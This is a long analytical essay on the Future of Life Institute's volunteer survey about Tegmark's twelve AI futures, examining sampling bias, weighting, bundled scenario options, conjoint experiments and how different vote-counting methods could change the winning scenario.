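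We can't assume that FLI's survey has the same errors, because being vaccinated and wanting superintelligence may be related to responding in quite different ways. But both large American surveys chose at random whom to invite, whereas FLI published an open link, which gave its respondents more room to select themselves.

### What weighting could repair

Weighting gives more influence to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented groups. It works well when the analyst knows which groups the respondents belong to and how big those groups are in the population, and when the respondents in each group think like the rest of that group.

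Suppose that 80% of FLI's respondents had university degrees, compared with 30% of the population, and that 70% of the graduates and 50% of the non-graduates who answered wanted superintelligence. These numbers are invented except for the 30%, which matches the share of American adults with a four-year degree in the census data that Bradley and colleagues used. The raw result would be 66% in favour. Weighting for education would lower it to 56% (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50%). If the respondents were typical of graduates and non-graduates in the population, 56% would be the right answer.

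But a non-graduate who reads a physicist's book about superintelligence, or follows a link from FLI's newsletter, may not be typical of non-graduates. If true support were 60% among all graduates and 30% among all non-graduates, the population figure would be 39%. Weighting would have removed only 10 points of a 27-point error.

The vaccine surveys had this problem. Delphi–Facebook did not weight for education, and even after its other adjustments, its share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points below the population's. Household Pulse did weight for education, as well as for race and ethnicity, but still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted a March wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook did. The reweighted estimate was about 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook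 in the same period, so most of the difference came from who was in the sample before weighting.

Weighting can also increase the error. In the invented example, each non-graduate would count more than nine times as much as each graduate, so a few unusual non-graduates could change the result a lot. Meng's formula for weighted samples includes an extra factor that grows with the variation in the weights. Here it would be about 1.6, so if the weights failed to reduce the correlation, the error would be about 60% larger than without weighting.

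In theory, an analyst could do better by weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of responding, so that someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance would count ten times as much as someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance. But nobody knows these probabilities for an open website, and small mistakes in the lowest ones produce enormous weights. Weighting also can't add the opinions of people who had no chance of responding.

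The most useful variables for weighting FLI's survey would probably be interest in AI, trust in technology and whether someone had read *Life 3.0*. Censuses don't record these, so an analyst would need a good random survey to find out how common each is. And since FLI hasn't published individual answers with background information, outsiders can't even make the usual corrections for age, sex and education.

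### What the volunteers can still show

FLI could reply that it was starting a conversation, not running an opinion poll, since Tegmark doesn't claim on the results page that the answers represent any population. In the podcast that Davey wrote up, Tegmark says he doesn't claim to have the answers and wants people to talk about these futures with friends at parties. He compares humanity to a student asking him for career advice. Listing only the accidents and illnesses she might suffer would be a terrible strategy, so he wants to hear where she hopes to be in twenty years. A survey can prompt people to think about what they want even if its sample is badly skewed.

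This is a fair defence, but it doesn't cover everything FLI wanted. Tegmark also told Conn that the conversation couldn't be left to "tech nerds" like himself and had to involve everybody. Adding another 10,000 people from the same podcasts and newsletters wouldn't necessarily make the respondents more varied. FLI also made the conversation easy to mistake for a poll by publishing percentages, and the Center for Reducing Suffering made that mistake.

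Volunteers are much better evidence that a view exists than of how common it is. If several hundred people chose the 1984 scenario, it would be hard to argue that nobody could want a surveillance state that prevents superintelligence, although a few of them may have been joking or clicked the wrong option. A large sample is useful here because it is more likely to include people with rare views. If one volunteer in a thousand holds an unusual view, a group of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it, while a group of 14,866 would include about 15 on average and almost certainly at least one.

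Volunteers can also explain their choices, and finding the survey through a podcast doesn't weaken someone's argument for the protector god. But the results page includes no explanations from respondents. To collect them, FLI would have needed to ask for them or draw them from the discussion at ageofai.org.

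## What does a vote for one scenario say about what the voter wants?

Even if FLI had surveyed a perfectly random sample, the votes wouldn't show which features people wanted, because each of the twelve scenarios is a bundled option, meaning an answer that combines several features. Someone who chose the protector god may have wanted more happiness, or a ruler they would never notice, or to avoid the other eleven scenarios.

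### Two utopias, feature by feature

Tegmark calls the egalitarian utopia the economic antithesis of the libertarian one, but the two differ in much more than economics.

| Feature | Libertarian utopia | Egalitarian utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Private property is the only thing the rules protect | Designs and goods are free, and people rent places to live |
| Guaranteed income | For people who sold land to the AIs, and for their descendants | For everyone, from the government |
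| Superintelligence | Many competing AIs | None |
| Power | Owners of property and technology, above all the AIs | Humans |
| Personal freedom | No rules against anything except violating property | A network of brain implants can immobilise people who seem about to commit a crime |
| Standing of machines | All intelligent beings can own property | Robots do nearly all the work and have no rights |

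The libertarian and egalitarian utopias both have a guaranteed income, but in the libertarian one, a person whose family never owned land has no claim to it. Conn mentions the income only in her summary of the egalitarian utopia, so someone who wanted a guaranteed income and read only the summaries would have found it in just one option, which excludes superintelligence.

Three people could therefore choose the egalitarian utopia and agree on very little. The first wants an income for everyone and would be glad if a superintelligence helped pay for it. The second wants nobody to build superintelligence and has no opinion about property. The third objects to private ownership. If a government proposed to ban superintelligence, the first would vote against the ban, the second would vote for it, and the third might not care.

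A voter who wants superintelligence can still choose a world without it. Suppose someone gives 5 points to an income for everyone, 2 points to having superintelligence and −4 points to being ruled by AI, and cares about nothing else. The egalitarian utopia scores 5. The libertarian utopia scores −2, because it has superintelligence but AIs hold most of the power and many people have no income. The benevolent dictator, who provides for everyone, scores 3. The enslaved god scores 7 if its human controllers share the wealth and 2 if they keep it. If this voter thought the chance of sharing was below 60%, they would choose the egalitarian utopia, and their vote would count as support for a world without superintelligence.

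Better statistics couldn't recover voters' reasons from the published shares. If each person had one vote, twelve shares that add up to 100% contain only eleven independent numbers, and the scenarios differ in more than eleven ways. Some features also appear in only one summary. For example, only the egalitarian utopia abolishes property, so nobody can tell from its share whether abolition attracted voters or put them off.

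### What the summaries leave out

Conn doesn't state in her summaries that the egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence. Readers would have to infer it by comparing its list of inhabitants with the libertarian utopia's, which is the same except that it ends with superintelligences. She is explicit about the absence of superintelligence in the other three worlds without it.

Other omissions make a scenario look gentler than it is in the book. Tegmark's benevolent dictator limits how many children people can have and sometimes imposes an instant death penalty. It also enforces the moral code of each sector. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, the AI makes them choose between going to jail and leaving the sector forever. Conn's phrase "strict rules" covers all of this, but a reader could just as easily take it to mean much milder rules.

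Omissions can also make a scenario look worse. In the book, the 1984 scenario begins with the idea that life is pretty nice with the technology we have, so we might as well keep it this way. Many people would find that sympathetic, but the summary leaves it out and keeps the word "Orwellian". A respondent who wanted to stop at today's technology might not have realised that 1984 was the closest option.

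Longer descriptions would prevent some misunderstandings, but they would also make votes harder to interpret because each scenario would bundle more features. Someone who has read about the bracelet, the sectors and the limits on children has more possible reasons to reject the benevolent dictator than someone who has read a single sentence.

### When a paraphrase changes the question

People who look up *Life 3.0* online may find versions of the scenarios that differ from Tegmark's. One widely read summary adds an AI or an AI disaster to all four of his worlds without superintelligence. The table compares three of these altered descriptions with Conn's wording, which matches the book's.

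| Scenario | Conn's version | Online version | What a vote would now mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | People coexist without property and with a guaranteed income | An advanced and fair AI makes sure everyone shares equally in prosperity | Support for an AI that distributes wealth, in place of a world that has no superintelligence |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research | A government or company uses superintelligent AI to watch and control everyone | Support for tyranny through superintelligence, in place of tyranny that prevents it |
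| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means before building superintelligence | A badly designed AI sets off a catastrophe | Acceptance of death by AI, in place of death without superintelligence |

The last change is smaller than it looks, because one route to self-destruction in the book does involve AI. Tegmark imagines two superpowers that each build billions of tiny attack drones, programmed to kill anyone without the right identification tag. Nobody wears both tags, so a war kills everyone. But he describes the drones as relatively dumb, far from superintelligence.

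The online version also changes the libertarian utopia by spreading its wealth widely. In the book, the wealth gap between the AIs and people in the human-only zones is much larger than the gap between Bill Gates and a homeless beggar. Removing that inequality and adding an AI to the egalitarian utopia makes the two worlds so similar that a voter would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

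Nothing suggests that FLI's respondents used this version. But anyone who repeats the survey with it, or reads the 2017 results with it in mind, could take a vote for the egalitarian utopia to mean the opposite of what it meant. Publishers can also alter a scenario. The German cover of Tegmark's book describes the enslaved god as an AI that humans seize and use to make advanced technology, and omits Conn's warning that the controllers might use it to do harm.

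The names may also have swayed people. Tegmark believes that all twelve futures have objectionable elements, yet he calls two of them utopias, while the name "Enslaved God" sounds immoral before the reader knows what happens. AI researchers usually call the same aim "control" or "boxing", which sounds more technical. The word "enslaved" also suggests that the AI suffers from its confinement, but the book leaves open whether it has any experiences, and without them it couldn't suffer. FLI could have measured the effect of the name by showing a random half of the respondents a plainer one, such as "AI under human control". If everything else stayed the same, any difference in support beyond chance would have come from the name.

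### Doubting the terms of the scenario

Every scenario has stipulations, which respondents must accept for the sake of the question. In the enslaved god scenario, there is only one superintelligence, and it stays confined. Tegmark explains that having only one matters because if rival groups each controlled a superintelligence, whoever seemed ahead would be tempted to strike first, and whoever was behind would be tempted to loosen the controls on their own AI. He also thinks that escape is hard to prevent in any case.

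A respondent who doesn't believe the AI would stay confined is voting on a different scenario from the one the survey describes. Suppose the voter who gave the enslaved god 7 points if its controllers share the wealth is now certain that they would share it. If this voter gives an escape −10 points and the egalitarian utopia 5, they will prefer the utopia when they think the chance of escape is above about 12%. Their vote would look like opposition to human control of AI, although they want human control and doubt that it would last. Doubts about the egalitarian utopia could change their vote again.

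There is good evidence that people reject the assumptions a survey question gives them, although it comes from a survey about population. A researcher recruited 403 college-educated Americans online and asked them to choose between two civilisations that would each last a million years. One had ten billion people in every generation, the other had one billion, and people in both were equally happy. The question ruled out resource depletion, environmental degradation and overpopulation. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one billion) to 7 (strongly prefer ten billion), the average answer was 3.56, slightly favouring the smaller civilisation.

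Of the 74 people who strongly preferred one billion, 25 mentioned resources, 22 crowding, 10 overpopulation and 8 the environment. Some gave several reasons, but only 17 reasons fell outside these four groups. So if everyone gave at least one reason, at least 57 of the 74, or 77%, cited something that the question had apparently ruled out. The question may not have ruled out crowding, because someone can dislike a busy planet even when it has enough for everybody. Without crowding, the minimum is 35 people, or 47%.

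Another 125 respondents were indifferent between the two civilisations. The researcher took this as a sign that respondents' rejection of the stipulations couldn't explain all the answers, but a commenter pointed out that it could explain some of the indifference too. A person might think that ten billion happy people would be better in principle, suspect that problems would arise despite the stipulations, and end up indifferent. Caviola and colleagues' participants may have reasoned the same way.

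The respondents' reluctance is more striking because they had just read a passage arguing that a larger population is better. They weren't representative of Americans and weren't asked about superintelligence. Still, if people can't set aside overpopulation when asked to, they will probably find it at least as hard to believe in an all-powerful AI that never escapes.

Another commenter suggested comparing populations of two billion and three billion, both well below today's, so that overcrowding would seem less of a threat. Surveys about superintelligence have no such easy fix, because nobody has experienced it. But FLI could have asked respondents how likely they thought each scenario was to work as described, and then compared the votes of people who thought it likely with the votes of people who doubted it.

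### Wanting a future and thinking it possible

Votes are also hard to interpret when respondents doubt that a future could ever come about, because they could read Tegmark's heading, "The Ideal Society?", to mean either the best world imaginable or the best one achievable.

The population survey shows how easily people confuse what they hope for with what they expect. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that they *hoped* humanity would spread to other solar systems. Of the 24 who disagreed most strongly, 11 explained that it was unlikely or impossible, or that humanity wouldn't survive that long. Those are reasons to doubt that it will happen, but they don't show that the person would be sorry if it did. Another 8 said that humanity would be a disaster for other solar systems, which is an objection to the future itself.

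The same confusion could split the votes of people who want the daily life of the egalitarian utopia. Those who doubt that the utopia would last might choose the gatekeeper, which Tegmark proposes as a fix, while those who take "ideal" literally would choose the egalitarian utopia itself.

People also answer differently when a question includes what they would have to give up. In the population survey, average agreement that we should do more to help future generations was 6.03 out of 7. It fell to 4.25 when respondents were asked whether they would accept taxes five percentage points higher, with no benefit to anyone alive today. Voting for a scenario doesn't require giving anything up. Someone can choose reversion after a tiring week at work without being willing to give up antibiotics, let alone accept a pandemic that kills most of humanity.

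To learn more about what respondents want, a survey could ask separately which future would be best if it were certain to last, which one people should try to bring about, and what the respondent would give up for it. The answers may differ for sensible reasons. A person might think the libertarian utopia would be wonderful but oppose any attempt to create it, because a failed attempt could leave the AIs in charge and humans without property.

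### Why describe whole societies at all?

Despite these problems, scenarios have an advantage over separate questions about each feature. People live in whole societies, and a feature that sounds good by itself, such as guaranteed income or human control, may be intolerable in combination with others.

Surveillance, for example, differs between scenarios. In the benevolent dictatorship, an AI watches everyone to keep them safe. In 1984, people keep one another in check with surveillance technology, and nobody has the power to change the rules. In the egalitarian utopia, people connect their own brains to the network that can stop them from moving. A respondent could accept one of these and find the other two horrifying, but their answer to "Do you support surveillance?" wouldn't show this.

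The value of human control depends just as much on who has it and how they govern. Tegmark argues that the people in charge of an enslaved god would need a system of government that could last for millennia. A single leader might be efficient but could become corrupt, while a group might collude or split into factions. Leaders would fail to adapt if their goals never changed, but could turn a good society into a terrible one if their goals changed too much. Supporting human control without knowing which humans have it, and how others could replace them, comes close to accepting whatever they do with it.

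Stories also make remote possibilities easier to judge. The phrase "neural implants" means little to most people. In *Manna*, the implants can exercise a person's body while they watch a film or read a book, and some people live almost entirely in virtual reality while the network feeds and washes them. A reader can tell fairly quickly whether that appeals to them. But a vivid detail may decide their vote even if it has little to do with the rest of the scenario, and each added detail makes the future less likely to turn out exactly as described.

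Plotting the scenarios by feature is a compromise. Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 26 possible futures on a chart with one axis for how much control humans keep and another for how much wellbeing results. The chart makes it easy to see that a future can rank high on one and low on the other. However, Globaia used its own judgement to position the futures. It also observes that most of them involve giving up control, but that pattern partly reflects which futures are on the list, and it doesn't show how people would trade control for wellbeing.

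### Separating the features with a conjoint experiment

Researchers can measure such trade-offs with a conjoint experiment, in which they randomly vary the options' features and estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. A small experiment could use three features with two versions each.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Humans make the final decisions | A superintelligent AI makes the final decisions |
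| Income | Everyone has the same guaranteed income | Income depends on what people own |
| Human freedom | People live as they like if they don't harm others | Strict rules govern daily life |

All the futures would contain a superintelligence, so a respondent who wanted a guaranteed income wouldn't have to give up superintelligence to get it. Three features with two versions each make eight possible futures, including some that the 2017 survey didn't offer. A computer would create two futures by choosing a version of each feature at random, with equal odds, and the respondent would pick the future they preferred, then repeat this for several more pairs. On average, the two futures would be identical in one pair in eight, but this would happen less often with more features.

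The table gives invented results. Each figure is the percentage of times people chose a future when it was offered, whatever the alternative. The eight figures average 50% because people choose one future from every pair.

| Control and freedom | Guaranteed income | Income from property |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide, people live freely | 72% | 56% |
| AI decides, people live freely | 70% | 54% |
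| Humans decide, strict rules | 52% | 36% |
| AI decides, strict rules | 38% | 22% |

The usual measure of a feature's influence is its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes, averaged over all the combinations of the other features and over the alternatives it competes with. For income in this design,

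AMCE = average over *c* and *f* of [*P*(guaranteed, *c*, *f*) − *P*(property, *c*, *f*)]

where *c* is who has control, *f* is how much freedom people have, and *P* is the probability of choosing that future. The difference is 16 points in every row, so the AMCE is 16 points. For freedom, it is 63% − 37% = 26 points. For human control, it is 54% − 46% = 8 points.

Because the survey combines features at random, scenarios with a guaranteed income describe free and strict societies about equally often. Comparing scenarios with and without a guaranteed income therefore isolates its effect, which wasn't possible with FLI's fixed bundles. With 1,000 respondents and five pairs each, the 95% margin of error for each effect would be about 2 points, or somewhat more if each person's answers resembled one another.

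The table also shows that features interact. Human control adds only 2 points when people live freely, but 14 points when strict rules govern their lives. In this invented population, people don't much mind an AI in charge if it leaves them alone. Reporting only the average of 8 points would hide this, so researchers should report both figures. The average also depends on the mix of futures in the survey, and human control would probably seem more important if most of them had strict rules.

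People with strong preferences have more influence on an AMCE, so it doesn't show what the majority wants. Suppose that 40% of respondents always choose the future with human control. The other 60% slightly prefer AI control, but consider it only when the two futures have the same income and freedom. When one future has human control and the other has AI control, the first group always chooses human control. The second group chooses it 37.5% of the time, because income and freedom both match in a quarter of these pairs, and in the rest they favour each side equally often. Human control therefore wins 62.5% of these pairs and has an AMCE of +12.5 points, even though most people would prefer AI control if everything else were equal.

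The method doesn't remove people's doubts about the stipulations either. A respondent may read that humans make the final decisions and privately assume that the AI would soon take over. They may also imagine features that the researchers left out, such as constant surveillance whenever an AI is in charge. The results still depend on the wording and on whether people vote for an ideal or for something achievable. If the respondents were volunteers from FLI's website, the effects would describe only those volunteers.

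More features would make the futures more realistic but harder to compare. Seven features with three versions each would produce 2,187 societies, many of which would get only a few votes. Researchers could estimate each feature's average effect quite well but would know little about any particular society. Some combinations would also make no sense, such as a world without technology in which robots provide everyone's income.

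Researchers could instead keep Tegmark's stories whole and vary one sentence. For the egalitarian utopia, they would randomly assign readers to three groups. The first would read Conn's summary unchanged, the second would read it with an added sentence saying that nobody has built superintelligence, and the third would read it with an added sentence saying that a superintelligence helps run the economy. If the first and third groups supported the scenario equally and the second supported it much less, that would probably be because many readers of Conn's summary assume that a superintelligence is there.

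## Would another way of counting have produced another winner?

Even if every respondent had understood all twelve scenarios, taken them at face value and answered honestly, the winner could have depended on how FLI counted the answers. Some counting methods favor a scenario that many people put first, while others favor one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

In an invented example, 100 people rank four of Tegmark's scenarios: the egalitarian utopia (E), the libertarian utopia (L), the protector god (P) and the enslaved god (G). None of the numbers come from FLI's survey.

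| People | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | E | P | G | L |
| 33 | L | P | G | E |
| 20 | P | E | L | G |
| 12 | G | P | L | E |

### Five counts of the same rankings

In a plurality count, each person names one option and the option named most often wins. The egalitarian utopia wins with 35 votes, but the count uses only first choices, so it leaves out the fact that 45 people ranked it last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a more extreme example with 21 voters, in which the plurality winner has eight first places and 13 last places, and would lose a two-way vote against any of its three rivals.

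In an approval count, people tick every option they find acceptable. If all 100 people ticked their top two, the protector god would get 100 ticks and the egalitarian utopia 55. The result depends on how many options people tick, and if everyone ticked only their favourite, the egalitarian utopia would win again. But to win, the protector god would need ticks from only 36 of the 80 people who rank it second, even if all 20 who rank it first also ticked the egalitarian utopia.

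The Borda count gives points by rank. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. The protector god, with 20 first places and 80 second places, gets 20 × 3 + 80 × 2 = 220 points and wins easily.

Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and moves its votes to each voter's next choice, repeating this until one option has a majority. Stairs (2024) notes in *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?* that some elections in Alaska and Maine use this method. Here, the enslaved god is eliminated first, and its 12 votes raise the protector god's total to 32. The libertarian utopia has 33, so the protector god is eliminated next. Its 20 original supporters prefer the egalitarian utopia and the 12 voters who had moved to it prefer the libertarian one, so the egalitarian utopia wins 55 to 45. If just one supporter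 of the libertarian utopia had swapped their top two choices, the libertarian utopia would have been eliminated instead, and the protector god would have won 65 to 35.

The protector god is the Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

| Count | E | L | P | G | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 35 | 33 | 20 | 12 | E |
| Approval, with everyone ticking their top two | 55 | 33 | 100 | 12 | P |
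| Borda points | 145 | 131 | 220 | 104 | P |
| Instant runoff, final round | 55 | 45 | Out | Out | E |
| Head-to-head vote against P | 35 | 33 | – | 12 | P |

In an example from EBSCO, a company that runs research databases, the plurality, Borda and instant-runoff counts each produce a different winner among three candidates. EBSCO quotes the mathematician Donald Saari, who writes that "the outcome may more accurately reflect which election procedure was used" than what voters prefer.

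### Does the protector god deserve to win?

The case for choosing a Condorcet winner is that a majority would object to any other choice. If the group picked the egalitarian utopia, 65 of the 100 people could object that they prefer the protector god.

But rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone scores their favourite 10 out of 10 and their last choice 0. If the 80 people who rank the protector god second give it only 2, and its own supporters give the egalitarian utopia 9, the egalitarian utopia averages 5.3 and the protector god 3.6. The protector god would then be a compromise that most people barely tolerate. This assumes that one person's 2 means the same as another's, which is hard to check.

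The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can also differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* discusses an example from Condorcet with 81 voters, in which A beats B by 41 to 40 but B has more Borda points, 109 to 101. Saari thinks B should win. He treats the opinions of 33 voters as cancelling out, because they form groups in which each of the three candidates comes first, second and third equally often. B leads among the other 48 by 28 to 20. A defender of Condorcet could reply that 21 of the 33 voters prefer A to B, and that their preferences should still count.

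With more options, the Condorcet winner can finish much further behind the points winner. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that voters can rank twelve options so that at least ten outscore the Condorcet winner, however many points each place earns, as long as a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one. Such rankings are probably rare.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. If a third of people rank three scenarios E > L > P, another third L > P > E and the rest P > E > L, then E beats L, L beats P and P beats E, each by two to one. Whichever scenario was chosen, a majority would prefer another.

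### Similar guardians can split the vote

Charles Martin, a Democrat, won Oregon's 1934 election for governor with 116,677 votes, although two Republicans received 182,442 between them. One of them, Peter Zimmerman, had narrowly lost the party's primary to the other, Joe Dunne, and then ran as an independent. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses this election to introduce vote splitting, where similar candidates divide supporters who might have elected one of them.

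Vote splitting can also be deliberate. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) retells a story from the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman, who ran for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Three of FLI's twelve options have an AI guardian: the benevolent dictator, the gatekeeper and the protector god. The table shows how the same 100 people could choose from different sets of options if each person ranks the three guardians next to one another.

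| Menu | First choices | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| The original four scenarios | E 35, L 33, P 20, G 12 | Egalitarian utopia |
| Libertarian utopia removed | P 53, E 35, G 12 | Protector god |
| Libertarian utopia removed, benevolent dictator (B) and gatekeeper (K) added | E 35, P 22, B 18, K 13, G 12 | Egalitarian utopia |

Respondents' preferences are the same in every row. When the libertarian utopia is removed, its 33 supporters vote for their second choice, the protector god, which then leads with 53 votes. Adding two more guardians splits those 53 votes three ways, and the egalitarian utopia leads again with the same 35. Merging the guardians into one option would put a guardian back in the lead.

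Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them with no other option in between. Instant runoff works well with clones. On the five-option menu, votes for eliminated guardians would pass to the remaining ones, and the last guardian would beat the egalitarian utopia by 65 to 35. But instant runoff can pick the wrong clone. In a 12-voter example from Berker and colleagues, it elects one of two clones even though nine voters prefer the other.

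*Obvious Independence of Clones (2022)* points out that clones can change the result under both plurality and Borda counts, and that their effect varies. Under Borda, clones can help the option they copy. Suppose the original menu gains three slightly worse copies of the egalitarian utopia, which everyone ranks directly below it. The egalitarian utopia gains three points from each of the 100 people, while the protector god gains three from each of the 65 who prefer it to the egalitarian utopia. The egalitarian utopia would then win by 445 points to 415.

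FLI's guardians are probably not clones, though. Someone who cares most about self-government could rank the gatekeeper first, because it leaves people in charge of nearly everything, and the benevolent dictator near the bottom. Merging the two would create an option that this person partly dislikes.

The gatekeeper might take votes from the egalitarian utopia, because Tegmark proposes it as a way to make that world last. If FLI added the gatekeeper to the original four scenarios and three supporters of the egalitarian utopia switched to it, the libertarian utopia would lead by 33 to 32. Yet 55 of the 100 people would still prefer the egalitarian utopia to the libertarian one.

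### When the leader has well under half

If each person chooses one of twelve scenarios, a scenario could lead with less than 9% of the votes. Even if it got 20%, four out of five people would have chosen something else. Some of them might like the leading scenario almost as much as their favourite, while others might dread it.

First choices put only loose limits on the result of a two-way vote. If *x*% of people put one scenario first and *y*% put another first, the first scenario's share in a vote between them could be anywhere from *x*% to (100 − *y*)%. In the invented electorate, 35% put the egalitarian utopia first and 20% put the protector god first, so the egalitarian utopia could get anything from 35% to 80%. It gets 35%, the lowest possible share. A scenario with more than half of first choices would win instant runoff immediately and beat every rival head to head, but it could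 still lose a Borda count.

Combining the majority answers to simpler questions can produce a result that no voter chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which 13 voters answer three yes-or-no questions. "No" wins each by seven to six, but no voter answers "no" to all three. Suppose the questions were whether to build superintelligence, whether AI helpers should be conscious and whether life should spread into space. Someone could combine the three majorities and report that people want a future with none of these things, though nobody in the group voted for that future.

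### Ranking the worst futures

People may find it easier to agree on what to avoid. A good future requires many things, and people disagree about what those are, but one terrible feature can be enough to rule a future out. Someone who wants to abolish property and someone who wants to protect it can both object to extinction because it would destroy what they each value. Most of the 2,000 American adults polled for the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) opposed developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable, a view people can share even if they want different futures.

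A majority may not agree on which scenario is worst. In the invented electorate of 100 people, 45 put the egalitarian utopia last, 35 the libertarian utopia and 20 the enslaved god. Nobody puts the protector god last.

Counting last places can also split votes. Suppose 60 out of 100 people fear extinction most, but divide their last places among three extinction scenarios: 24 choose the conquerors, 20 self-destruction and 16 the descendants. If another 30 put 1984 last, it would look like the most feared future, although twice as many people fear extinction most. A better question would let people tick every future they consider unacceptable, so they could reject all three extinction scenarios. Even if everyone did, there would still be nine futures to choose from, including 1984.

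### What Arrow proved

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet five conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out:

- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It must always produce a consistent collective ranking, which may include ties but not cycles.
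- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must do so too.
- There must be no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever other people want.
- The collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Ranking options by head-to-head majority votes fails the second condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the last condition. Suppose the egalitarian utopia's 35 supporters try to hurt its main rival, the protector god, by moving it from second place to last. The protector god drops from 220 points to 150, but the libertarian utopia rises from 131 to 166 and wins, which gives the 35 supporters the future they like least. The libertarian utopia has also overtaken the egalitarian one, which stays at 145, even though nobody changed the order of those two in their ranking.

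Arrow's theorem doesn't mean that all counts are equally good, or that more detailed ballots are pointless. With full rankings, a researcher could run several counts and see whether they produce the same winner. Some sets of preferences also avoid the problem. If people could place the scenarios along a single line, and each person liked a scenario less the further it was from their favourite, head-to-head votes among an odd number of people would never produce a cycle. Only the two scenarios at the ends of that line could be anyone's last choice. Voters in the invented electorate rank three different scenarios last, so their preferences don't fit such a line, but the electorate still has a Condorcet winner.

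People could also grade each scenario, say from "terrible" to "excellent", and researchers could order the scenarios by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, because a grade contains information that a ranking leaves out. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem didn't cover this kind of voting. The method works well only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. It would probably suit a survey of twelve futures better than a full ranking would, since people often struggle to rank that many options.

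### What depends on FLI's response format

The table shows how much FLI's unknown response format matters, using an invented leading share of 35% and assuming that FLI divided the votes or ticks by the number of respondents.

| What respondents could do | What a leading share of 35% would mean | What FLI could calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one scenario | 35% put it first | A plurality count |
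| Tick any number | 35% found it acceptable, if that is how they understood a tick | An approval count |
| Tick exactly two | 35% had it in their top two | A top-two count |
| Rank all twelve | It depends on what FLI put in the chart | Plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and head-to-head counts |

A 35% share would be a worse result for a scenario if people could tick any number of options, because the other 65% could have ticked it too and chose not to. The three similar guardian scenarios would be most likely to split the vote if people could choose only one. With unlimited ticks, someone who liked all three could tick them all.

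Asking people to tick a fixed number of options can give similar options an advantage. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website that asks people to vote for their two favourite cameras. If 60% prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak and the rest rank them in the opposite order, everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If the list has two similar Sony models, the 60% vote for both, and a Sony wins. Similar guardians could have gained in the same way if FLI had asked people to tick a fixed number of options.

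If respondents ranked the scenarios and FLI kept the individual answers, FLI could still check whether another way of counting would have produced a different winner. If respondents chose only one scenario, no reanalysis could recover their second choices.

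## Who has repeated or adapted the exercise since, and what did they find?

Nobody seems to have repeated FLI's exercise with volunteers and published the results, though a new survey could have asked for second choices from the start. The nearest attempts are two plans that were apparently never carried out and a poll at one of FLI's conferences, for which FLI posted no figures. Other surveys of volunteers have asked for forecasts, views on stopping AI, or everyday hopes.

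### Two plans for a better survey

An independent researcher with a master's degree in philosophy planned a survey called Choice of Futures, about what people want the world to look like in roughly 50 years. Much like Tegmark, the researcher argued that technical experts can work out which actions lead to which outcomes, but no expert can tell people which outcome to want. The researcher warned that if the public stays silent, corporations, wealthy interest groups and technocrats will in effect choose for everyone.

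But the method would have been quite different. FLI offered twelve finished worlds, while the researcher wanted to collect competing goals and fears and study how people trade one against another. One trade-off was between a slower life with more forest and wild land, and rapid technological change with ever more consumer goods. Another came from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology could make civilisation very easy to destroy. The researcher argued that if Bostrom is right, people will have to give up continued technological progress, freedom from state oversight or a high degree of safety from extinction.

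Some of Tegmark's scenarios settle that trade-off in advance. Reversion gives up technology, 1984 gives up privacy and some research, and the libertarian utopia keeps technology and freedom but leaves humans at the mercy of the AIs. Asking people whether they would sacrifice technology, privacy or safety would reveal more about their reasons than asking them to vote for one of these worlds. But it would show only what each person values least, since someone who gives up privacy might care most about technology or safety. Respondents who think Bostrom is wrong would also have no reason to give up any of the three.

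The researcher asked other people to submit the goals and fears, and approached groups likely to have controversial or unusual ideas about utopia. This makes the survey less likely to leave out a future because its designer hadn't thought of it, but somebody would still have to cut the submissions to a list short enough for respondents to finish. It is unclear whether the survey ever ran, and no results seem to have appeared.

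The other plan appears in *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, an excerpt from a 2019 application to a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of the University of Oxford. The applicant wanted to show people fairly detailed summaries of futures from Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and from *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulated human minds. The samples would have been large, representative and drawn from several countries.

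The applicant thought detail was important because people seem to dislike futures that maximise one thing they value at the expense of everything else. A world of pure happiness, for example, sounds bleak if the description mentions nothing but happiness. Longer descriptions also bundle more features together. To partly address that problem, the surveys would have included experiments that varied the wording, background information and arguments, in part to find out how fragile people's preferences are. If one extra argument moved a third of respondents from one scenario to another, readers should give the original ranking little weight.

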